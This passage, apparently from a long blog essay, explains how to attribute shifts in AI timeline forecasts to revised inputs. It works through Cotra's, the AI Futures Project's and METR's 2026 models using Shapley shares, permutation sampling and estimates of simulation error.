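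None of these numbers is in years, and they are difficult to convert. Cotra's correction for cheaper computation was 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. The forecast had computation per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, so the correction equals about eight years of hardware progress. It should have moved the median by less than that, because spending was also growing and algorithms were improving, which would have made up the same factor sooner. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of 2022, the new data requirement would roughly cancel the cheaper hardware, because it raises the computation needed by 100,000^0.2, a factor of 10.

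Whether the data revision moves the date earlier or later depends on the rest of the model. Cotra had fixed the size of the AI by analogy with the brain, so needing more data increased the computation required for training and pushed the date later. A forecaster who had instead fixed a level of performance would have moved the date earlier, because the same research showed how to reach that level with less computation.

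Cotra's increased confidence that existing methods would work if scaled up far enough can explain at most about a third of the 20-point rise in the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra had already put an 80% chance on those methods working, so complete certainty would have raised the chance of transformative AI by at most a quarter. That is an increase from 15% to just under 19% if this revision is applied first, or from 28% to 35% if it is applied last. The actual contribution was probably much smaller, since Cotra described the gain in confidence as modest.

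The top three reasons are hard to separate. Once automating AI research was enough for an AI to count as transformative, it mattered less whether the first such AI could learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Training on short tasks then looked more adequate, which is why Cotra thought it more important to include scaled-up language models as a separate scenario. The first reason also lowers the bar for the milestone, so some of the ten-year shift may come from changing the question rather than from expecting AI to improve faster.

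According to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, even though most of the assumptions that Cotra's contemporaries challenged have held up. Finding each listed reason sound therefore does not confirm the median, because one wrong growth rate can move it by decades.

Cotra has continued to revise towards faster progress. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best AI systems would have a 24-hour time horizon at 50% success by the end of the year. By March, Cotra (2026) considered this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. These estimates imply a doubling time of two months, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the older figure were exact, the doubling time could be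 anywhere from under a month to more than two years.

### Four reasons but only two inputs

Opus 4.6 was also among the reasons for the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The project listed four main reasons:

- It switched to a new version of METR's time horizon measurements.
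- It added results for three new models, including Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters shortened the current doubling time of the time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one.

The four reasons overlap, because the new measurements and the new models are two of the project's three grounds for shortening the doubling time. A list that gave each reason its own size could easily count the same months twice. The new measurements might also have had a separate effect by changing the model's starting horizon.

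Other considerations in the update don't correspond to any input. The project estimated that if events kept moving about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, the automated coder would arrive in 2028. It also gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automation even sooner. Neither can have a v(S) unless the forecaster records how it changed the median.

Lifland's revision is probably a poor control for estimating how much Kokotajlo's cut to the required horizon moved his median. Both forecasters shortened the doubling time, but only Kokotajlo is reported to have cut the required horizon. Both medians moved by about a year and a half, so the comparison would imply that the cut had almost no effect, which is hard to believe of a threefold reduction in what the AI has to achieve.

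The comparison fails because the two forecasters differ in other ways. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time by 1.5 months and Lifland by one month. Lifland required a horizon of 125 years, which takes more doublings to reach, so each month cut from the doubling time saves more time overall. Their medians also include judgements made outside the model, so Lifland's shift would include any change in those judgements.

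### A doubling-time illustration

A simple formula shows how Kokotajlo's two revisions might divide the credit. It is a simplification and much cruder than the project's model. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate, and a working year has 2,000 hours. The wait in months is then

doubling time × log₂(required horizon / 1 hour).

| | Doubling time 5.5 months | Doubling time 4 months |
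|---|---|---|
| Required horizon 3 years | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| Required horizon 1 year | 60.3 | 43.9 |

Kokotajlo's revisions to the doubling time and the required horizon together shorten the wait from 69.0 months to 43.9. Revising the doubling time shortens it by 18.8 months if done first and 16.4 if done second. Revising the required horizon shortens it by 8.7 months if done first and 6.3 if done second. The Shapley shares, which average over the two orders, are 17.6 months for the doubling time and 7.5 for the required horizon.

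In the three-input example, the order determined whether compute growth or algorithmic growth got more credit. Here the doubling time gets more credit than the required horizon in both orders, by about 12 months if the doubling time comes first and 8 months if it comes second.

The shorter doubling time cuts the wait by 27%, and the lower requirement cuts it by 13%. Their interaction is only 2.4 months, too small to change which revision has the larger effect. That ranking would hold for any starting horizon below about 36 hours.

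The comparison with Lifland works when both forecasters' cuts in doubling time save about the same number of months. By the formula, Lifland's cut from 5.5 months to 4.5 saves 17.9 months with a 125-year requirement, close to the 18.8 that Kokotajlo's larger cut saves. Subtracting Lifland's shift from Kokotajlo's therefore gives −7.2 months for the required horizon, which is within the correct range only by coincidence. If Lifland had required ten years, the same subtraction would give −10.9 months, a larger shift than the cut in the required horizon produces, whichever revision is applied first.

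### Lifland's substitution between two forecasters

The project's own model offers a partial check. A reader had asked what separated the two forecasts, and Lifland answered on the AI Futures Project's blog by changing Kokotajlo's April parameters one after another in median-parameter runs:

| Step | Automated coder | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's parameters | June 2028 | |
| Doubling time raised from 4 months to 4.5 | October 2028 | +4 months |
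| Required horizon raised from 1 year to 125 | December 2029 | +14 months |
| All other parameters set to Lifland's | November 2029 | −1 month |

This is sequential substitution in a stated order, and Lifland linked to each run so readers could repeat it. The last line is a net figure, so it could include larger differences that cancel out.

The simplified formula would give +5.5 months for the doubling time and +31.3 months for the required horizon. It greatly overstates the second effect because its doublings never get shorter. In the project's model, the seven doublings between one year and 125 years take 14 months, an average of two months each.

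These results allow a rough estimate of the effects of Kokotajlo's April revisions in the full model. If changing the doubling time by half a month shifts the median by four months, cutting it by 1.5 months shifts the median by about a year. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. These come early in the range, where doublings should take longer than average, so this revision probably shifted the median by at least three months. The two revisions rank in the same order as in the formula.

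Between the two forecasters, however, the required horizon matters far more than the doubling time. Their required horizons differ by a factor of 125 and their doubling times by half a month. Kokotajlo, by comparison, revised his own required horizon by a factor of three and his doubling time by a month and a half. Which input matters most therefore depends on which two forecasts a reader compares.

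The parameters account for 17 months of difference, but the published medians were about two years apart. Lifland guessed that the largest remaining disagreement was over Kokotajlo's intuition that extrapolating the progress of coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028.

### August 2026: many changes and a small shift

In August the project reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put Kokotajlo's median at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030, each roughly half a year earlier than in April. For Kokotajlo this is a bigger change than "slightly" suggests, because it removed about a third of the time left until his median.

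The model behind these dates had changed a great deal. In April it used time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. The AI Futures Project now added two other methods, or anchors, one based on coding uplift and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster gave the three anchors weights, with the most on uplift, and the model combined their results. Other changes pushed in different directions:

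| Change | Likely effect on the automated-coder date | Size given |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift and revenue anchors | small, since all three anchors gave similar dates | none |
| No longer assuming that AI has no effect on today's pace of research | later | none |
| Forecasting only the fastest technically feasible course | earlier, for anyone who had allowed for deliberate slowdowns | none |
| Kokotajlo's comparison with the pace of *AI 2027* | earlier | one month |

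The third change alters the question being forecast. The project had implied that its forecasts allowed for government action and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters had left these delays out. Clarifying the question could therefore shift one forecaster's median but not another's. Other changes, such as the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, mainly affect the forecast for the period after coding is automated.

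Small net shifts like these can result from large contributions that offset each other. Suppose a forecaster using the simplified formula shortens the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, as Kokotajlo did, but raises the required horizon from 3 years to 78 years. The wait stays at 69 months. The Shapley shares are about −22 months for the doubling time and +22 months for the requirement, so a reader who rejected only one of the revisions would have a very different forecast.

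Percentages are useless here. With no net shift, they would require dividing by zero, and close to zero they swing wildly:

| New required horizon | Net shift | Doubling time's share | As a percentage of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 years | −0.25 months | −22.3 months | +8,900% |
| 80 years | +0.12 months | −22.4 months | −18,400% |

The contribution in months barely changes between the rows. A forecaster who wants percentages could divide by the sum of the contributions' absolute sizes, which would give each revision about 50%. But those percentages hide the direction of each effect, and they change if the forecaster merges two inputs whose effects cancel. Contributions in months, with a plus or minus sign, are easier to use.

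Revisions can also cancel because of how forecasters choose inputs. Someone who adjusts a second input because the first moved the date too far will end up with large opposing contributions and a small net shift, which is then weak evidence that the old forecast was right. The project's members acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while setting parameters, although Lifland looked at the output of a simple uplift model beforehand.

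### Giving credit to mixture weights

The anch
or weights are also inputs. Their effect, like that of the branch probabilities in the two-branch forecast, is easiest to see in the chance of arrival by a fixed date, which is the weighted average of the chances under each anchor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time horizon anchor gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028, the uplift anchor 56% and the revenue anchor 47%. The forecaster used to rely on time horizons alone and now gives the three anchors weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. All the new weight comes from the time horizon anchor, so the uplift anchor adds 0.5 × (56 − 50) = 3 points and the revenue anchor subtracts 0.2 × (50 − 47) = 0.6 points. The chance rises from 50% to 52.4%.

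A new anchor can greatly affect a forecaster's confidence while accounting for almost none of a shift. If all three anchors had given 50%, their weights would not have affected this chance. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because the three methods agreed, and that added confidence would affect the forecast's width more than its median.

Weights interact strongly with the inputs of each anchor. Suppose the forecaster also revises the time horizon parameters, lowering that anchor's chance from 50% to 40%:

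| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon anchor gives 50% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Time horizon anchor gives 40% | 40.0% | 49.4% |

The revised parameters lower the chance by 10 points under the old weights but by only 3 under the new ones. Their Shapley share is −6.5 points, and the weights' share is +5.9. The net change is −0.6 points, so the headline figure would barely reflect either revision.

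Something similar should apply to Kokotajlo's April inputs. The uplift anchor doesn't use the time horizon's doubling time or the required horizon, so another revision to either would now affect only part of the mixture. When the uplift anchor had no weight, its parameters had no effect. The simplest approach is to count a new anchor, its parameters and its weight as one input when it first appears, and to count them separately in later updates.

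The forecaster can compute the median by reweighting the saved runs from each anchor. The median of a mixture can jump, as in the two-branch forecast, but this is less likely when the anchors give similar dates.

### The November update's largest reason

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They named METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest source of the change in their forecast but didn't say how many months the report had shifted it.

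Their other methods give only a loose idea of METR's contribution. Extrapolating AI companies' self-reported labour uplift put the milestone in mid 2028, not much earlier than Kokotajlo's August median of around the end of that year. Filtering the model's runs to match METR's findings put it in February 2027. Because the methods differ, the gap between these two dates doesn't measure METR's contribution. To measure it, the forecasters would have to state what they would have predicted without METR's findings.

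The filtered result also relies on unusual runs. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the group's most aggressive, had less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The group looked for the parameters or modelling choices that had made the model too slow, but reached no strong conclusions.

The figure of 1.7 depends on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the increase gives a factor of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while taking 80% of the logarithm of the doubling gives 2^0.8 = 1.74, which is closer to the group's 1.7. Tadepalli argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If AI accounted for only half of it, the logarithmic calculation would give 1.4, and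 the group would have kept a different set of runs.

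## METR's eight-parameter model: the cost and precision of a full attribution

To measure how much each reason contributed to an update, a forecaster has to run the model with many combinations of old and new inputs. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs, which makes small models attractive. In February 2026, METR published an eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa that simplifies the 33-parameter AI Futures Model.

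Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and made its assumptions deliberately conservative. Time horizons play no part in it, and AI never automates all of AI research, only a fraction f that approaches 100%. Software efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where L is human research labour and C is computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so at 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as much labour, and at 99% a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder further gains become as software improves. The automated fraction follows an S-shaped logistic curve σ in effective compute:

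f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E]).

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks. Kwa calls v the automation velocity, and its inverse, 1/v, measures how slowly automation responds to better AI. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
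| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Fraction of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns to software research, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

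Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses. The model draws the uncertain parameters independently from triangular distributions, which make values near the ends of a range rare. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032.

A rough calculation comes close to that date. Effective compute at first grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year. If AI has automated a fraction f₀ so far and growth stays constant, the wait in years is

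(1/v) × [ln 99 − ln(f₀ / (1 − f₀))] / ln 13.

With f₀ at 37.5% and slowness at 2.85, the middles of their ranges, the wait is 5.7 years, ending in September 2031. Kwa's median is later, perhaps partly because compute growth slows after 2029.

### What one-parameter curves leave out

Kwa's sensitivity analysis plots the median year against each parameter in turn while sampling the others. Diminishing returns and the slowness of automation delay the median most, and the other parameters have modest effects. The median reaches 2036 only when slowness exceeds 3.6, and a β of 0.9 still gives 2034. Kwa concludes that both would have to be high for a date after 2036. The slowness curve doesn't quite support this, because slowness values between 3.6 and 4.2, the top of the assumed range, reach 2036 with β sampled as usual.

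The rough formula shows why the two parameters should reinforce each other. Slower automation increases the amount of progress needed, and stronger diminishing returns reduce the speed of progress. Here are the waits for three values of slowness and three invented growth rates, the lowest of which represents strong diminishing returns:

| Slowness | 24-fold growth a year | 13-fold | 7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
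| 1.5 | 2.4 years | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2.85 | 4.6 years | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 4.2 | 6.7 years | 8.4 | 11.0 |

Cutting growth from 13-fold to 7-fold adds 0.9 years when automation is easy and 2.7 years when it is slow. Only the bottom right corner falls after 2036, which is consistent with Kwa's conclusion.

Sensitivity curves would not show this interaction. If the three values of each input are equally likely, the curve for growth is the middle row, because the middle wait in each column is the median. The curve for slowness is the middle column. The corners appear in neither curve, so changing the 11-year wait to 9 or 20 years would leave both curves the same. To find an interaction, a forecaster can draw one parameter's curve twice, with a second parameter fixed at a low value and then at a high one. If the two curves aren't parallel, the parameters interact. With eight parameters, there are 28 pairs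 to check.

A parameter with a flat curve may still affect the forecast when other parameters change. Kwa explains that labour's share of the returns has little effect because labour and compute are both growing quickly. If a forecaster sharply cut compute growth, that reason would no longer hold, and labour's share might matter a good deal.

The curves also fix an input at one value, whereas forecasters often revise a whole range. Kwa mentions that the researcher David Rein would put slowness between 2.1 and 4.2. Moving to the middle of Rein's range adds 0.6 years by the rough formula, but his range is also narrower, so finding its effect on the median requires another simulation.

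Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* changes inputs one at a time in an older model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach. That model asks when an AI could write a scientific paper that a human judge can't tell from a scientist's. Two of its inputs are the length of text over which the AI must fool the judge, and a handicap, the number of times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. The original median was 2033:

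| Change | New median |
|---|---|
| Required length raised tenfold | 2057 |
| Handicap's 80% interval changed from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2039 |
| Handicap's 80% interval changed from 6.6–433 to 2–5 | 2076 |

The first two changes together would probably give a date later than 2076, although adding their separate effects of 24 and 6 years gives 2063. In this model, length and handicap affect the date only through their ratio. The second change lowers the middle of the handicap's range 2.4-fold, so the two changes together raise the ratio 24-fold. The third change raises it only 17-fold and gives 2076.

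Kwa wrote the simpler model partly because of one such swing in the AI Futures Model. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One of the model's developers replied that the date could move arbitrarily far into the future, since the parameter also allows doublings to get harder. With that developer's own settings, equally hard doublings gave 2035. Kwa preferred to use coding uplift. One member of the team doubted that measuring uplift would narrow the uncertainty much, while another thought it could be much stronger evidence than time horizons. By August, uplift was the AI Futures Project's favourite method, partly because disagreements about accelerating growth affect uplift forecasts far less.

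This parameter's value affects the credit for other revisions even when nobody revises it. A change that makes the wait from early 2026 a tenth longer delays a 2028 date by two to three months and a 2049 date by more than two years.

### Counting the runs

Calculating exact Shapley shares for k revised inputs requires the median for each of the 2^k combinations of old and revised values. Eight inputs require 256 medians. If all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model were revised, the calculation would require about 8.6 billion.

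A user of that model's website said it took about a second to respond, and a developer replied that a tenth of a second would be hard to reach because a server solves the equations. At one second per run and 10,000 runs per median, a full attribution for eight inputs would take 2.56 million seconds, or about 30 days, on one processor. The runs are independent, so a hundred processors would need about seven hours. For 33 inputs, one processor would need 2.7 million years.

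Most updates are much smaller, because only revised inputs count. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update changed about four inputs for Kokotajlo, counting the new time horizon data as one and a minor revision to current coding uplift as another. Attributing a change to four inputs requires 16 medians, which take less than two days to compute on one processor.

Grouping reduces the number of combinations when the list is long. A forecaster could keep the five parameters on the website's main sliders separate, since the developers chose them for their large effects, and put the other 28 into three groups. That makes eight inputs and 256 medians again, but each group gets only a single share of the change.

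### Sampling orders at random

The other remedy keeps all the inputs separate but averages over a random sample of orders. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this efficiently. The forecaster starts from the old forecast and revises the inputs one at a time in a random order, calculating the median after each step. One pass takes k + 1 medians and gives every input one credit.

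The old and new medians are the same in every pass, so 100 orders of 33 inputs need at most 3,202 medians. Computing them takes about a year on one processor, or less than four days on a hundred. Different orders also share some combinations, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing each result for reuse. *Confounder Analysis in Measuring Representation in Product Funnels* (2022) suggests sampling when there are more than about six inputs. But for a timeline model with eight, the exact calculation is often better, because it needs 256 medians and even 37 orders without stored results need more.

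The standard error of a sampled share is the standard deviation of the input's credits across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the three-input example, the gap's credits range from −6 to −15 years, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. Sampling 100 random orders would give the gap's share a standard error of 0.38 years, and halving that error would take 400 orders.

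Pairing each order with its reverse can give a much more precise estimate than using independent orders. An input that comes early in one order comes late in the other, so a high credit in one is often offset by a low credit in the other. For the gap, the three possible pairs average −10.5, −10.5 and −8.75 years. A single pair has a standard error of 0.8 years, compared with 2.7 for two independent orders. Mitchell and colleagues also test ways of choosing orders that differ as much as possible from those already used. In theory, the error of one of these methods is inversely proportional to the number of orders, instead of to its square root. The extra work of choosing orders is worthwhile when each median takes hours to compute.

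A forecaster can set the number of orders in advance, but guarantees that hold for any model are expensive. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives the bound

orders ≥ (2r²k / ε²) × ln(2k / δ),

where r is the range of possible medians, ε the allowed error for all the shares combined, and δ the chance of exceeding it. For eight inputs, a range of ten years, an error of one year and a 5% chance, this comes to about 9,200 orders. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) also covers the case where the variance of an input's credits is known. A forecaster can estimate that variance from the first few dozen orders, then continue until the input with the most variable credits is precise enough.

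### The sampling error of a median

Sampling every order would still leave some error, because each v(S) comes from a limited number of runs. Among n runs, the fraction that reach the milestone by the true median date has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Dividing by the density at the median, f(m), converts this into years:

standard error of the median = 1 / (2 × f(m) × √n).

With a density of 0.1 a year, 10,000 runs give an error of 0.05 years, or 18 days. With 40 runs, the number of trajectories in Kwa's graphs, the error is 0.8 years. Kwa's dates are more concentrated than that density implies, so the error would be smaller. With a density of 0.2 a year, 40 runs would give an error of 0.4 years. That is large enough to explain why Kwa gives the median as "late 2032" in one place and "mid-2032" in another, if both figures came from samples of that size.

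The error varies with the combination of inputs. Combinations that push the milestone far into the future often have flatter distributions, and at a density of 0.04 the error from 10,000 runs rises to 0.125 years. The formula also fails where the density drops to zero beside the median. In the earlier two-branch forecast with a 52% chance of fast progress, there is about a 34% chance that fewer than half of 40 runs fall in the fast branch, and the median then jumps by more than four years.

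Every swap-in or swap-out effect is a difference between two medians. If the two medians come from independent, equally noisy runs, the standard error of the effect is √2 times that of one median, or 0.07 years with 10,000 runs and 1.1 years with 40. The estimated 0.6-year effect of Rein's range for slowness would be too small to detect with 40 runs. For the 5,000 runs behind each of Lifland's May 2025 effects, the same density gives a standard error of 1.2 months, consistent with Lifland's own estimate of a month or two.

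The residual is noisier still. With seven inputs it equals

v(N) − (sum of the seven swap-in medians) + 6 × v(∅).

Any error in the old median therefore counts six times. The residual's standard error is √44, or 6.6, times that of a single median. With 5,000 runs and a density of 0.1, that is 5.6 months. A forecaster who wants to know whether a residual comes from interaction should put extra runs into the old median first. Errors in the intermediate medians cancel when sequential credits are added up, because each error raises one credit and lowers the next by the same amount.

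With eight inputs, each Shapley share averages over 128 differences, so it is less noisy than a swap effect. Its standard error is 0.28 times that of a single median. About 760 runs per median would therefore give each share a standard error of 0.05 years, still assuming a density of 0.1. If the forecaster keeps 10,000 runs for the 18 medians behind the swap-in and swap-out effects and uses 760 for the other 238, the calculation takes about four days instead of 30.

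### Reusing the same random draws

A forecaster can reduce the error in the difference between two medians without more runs by using common random numbers, which means giving both simulations the same draws. If run 17 has a slow draw for automation in the old forecast, it has an equally slow one in the new forecast. The two medians then have similar random errors, which largely cancel when the forecaster subtracts one median from the other.

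The benefit depends on how many runs stay in the same half of the distribution. Suppose 95% of the runs are before the median in both forecasts or after it in both. The correlation between the two sample medians is then about 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, and with equal densities the standard error of their difference is

√(2 × (1 − 0.9)) × 0.05 = 0.022 years,

compared with 0.07 for independent draws. Getting the same precision from independent draws would take ten times as many runs. A revision that reshuffles the runs more thoroughly, such as a new equation that makes different inputs important, brings a smaller gain.

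Setting the same random seed may not be enough. If the new version draws one more random number per run than the old one, every later draw goes to a different input or run. It is safer to save a table of percentiles, with one row per run and one column per input, and convert each percentile with the old or new distribution as required. An input that was a single number in the old version still needs its own column.

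The forecaster can also bootstrap an interval for each share from the saved results, without running the model again. With eight inputs, the dates form a table with a row for each run and 256 columns, one for each combination. The forecaster draws rows at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the old one, then recalculates the 256 medians and the eight shares. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each share form its interval. Each row must stay whole so that the random variation shared by the columns still cancels. If the forecaster sampled orders, they must resample those too, keeping each order with its reverse.

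Such an interval covers only the noise of the simulation, not the differences between orders.

### A reporting procedure

For a timeline update, the work could go in this order:

1. Archive runnable copies of both versions with their parameter files. The code that uvafan published as *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* has separate folders for the original timeline model and the May 2025 update.
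2. Fix the list of inputs and any groups before looking at results. Combine revisions that make no sense apart, and list judgement-based adjustments separately.
3. Save one table of random percentiles and use it for every combination.
4. Calculate the old and new medians and those for the swap-in and swap-out effects, using the most runs for these.
5. Calculate the remaining v(S), or sample orders in reversed pairs if there are too many.
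6. Publish both effects, the range over orders, the Shapley share and the intervals for each input.

Archiving matters because parameters alone may not reproduce an old forecast. In August the AI Futures Project changed its model's code as well as its parameters, so entering April's values in the new version might not give April's median.

For the three-input example, the published table could look like this. The intervals assume that each of the eight medians came from an independent simulation with a standard error of 0.05 years:

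| Input | Swap-in effect (±0.14) | Swap-out effect (±0.14) | Range over orders | Shapley share (±0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | −6 | −15 | −15 to −6 | −9.92 |
| Compute growth | +8 | +7.5 | +4 to +15 | +8.33 |
| Algorithmic growth | +3 | +5 | +1.5 to +10 | +4.58 |

When there are many inputs, noise can make the range too wide, because the range depends on the most extreme measured differences. Suppose one of eight inputs has the same effect in every combination of the others. With 10,000 independent runs per median and a density of 0.1, the largest and smallest of its 128 measured effects would still differ by about 0.37 years, or more than four months. Common random numbers reduce this error, and repeating the extreme combinations with fresh draws would show how much of the measured range is real.

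The forecaster should also publish the values of v(S). For eight inputs, they fit in a 256-line file, where a reader who rejects any three of the revisions can look up the median given the other five.
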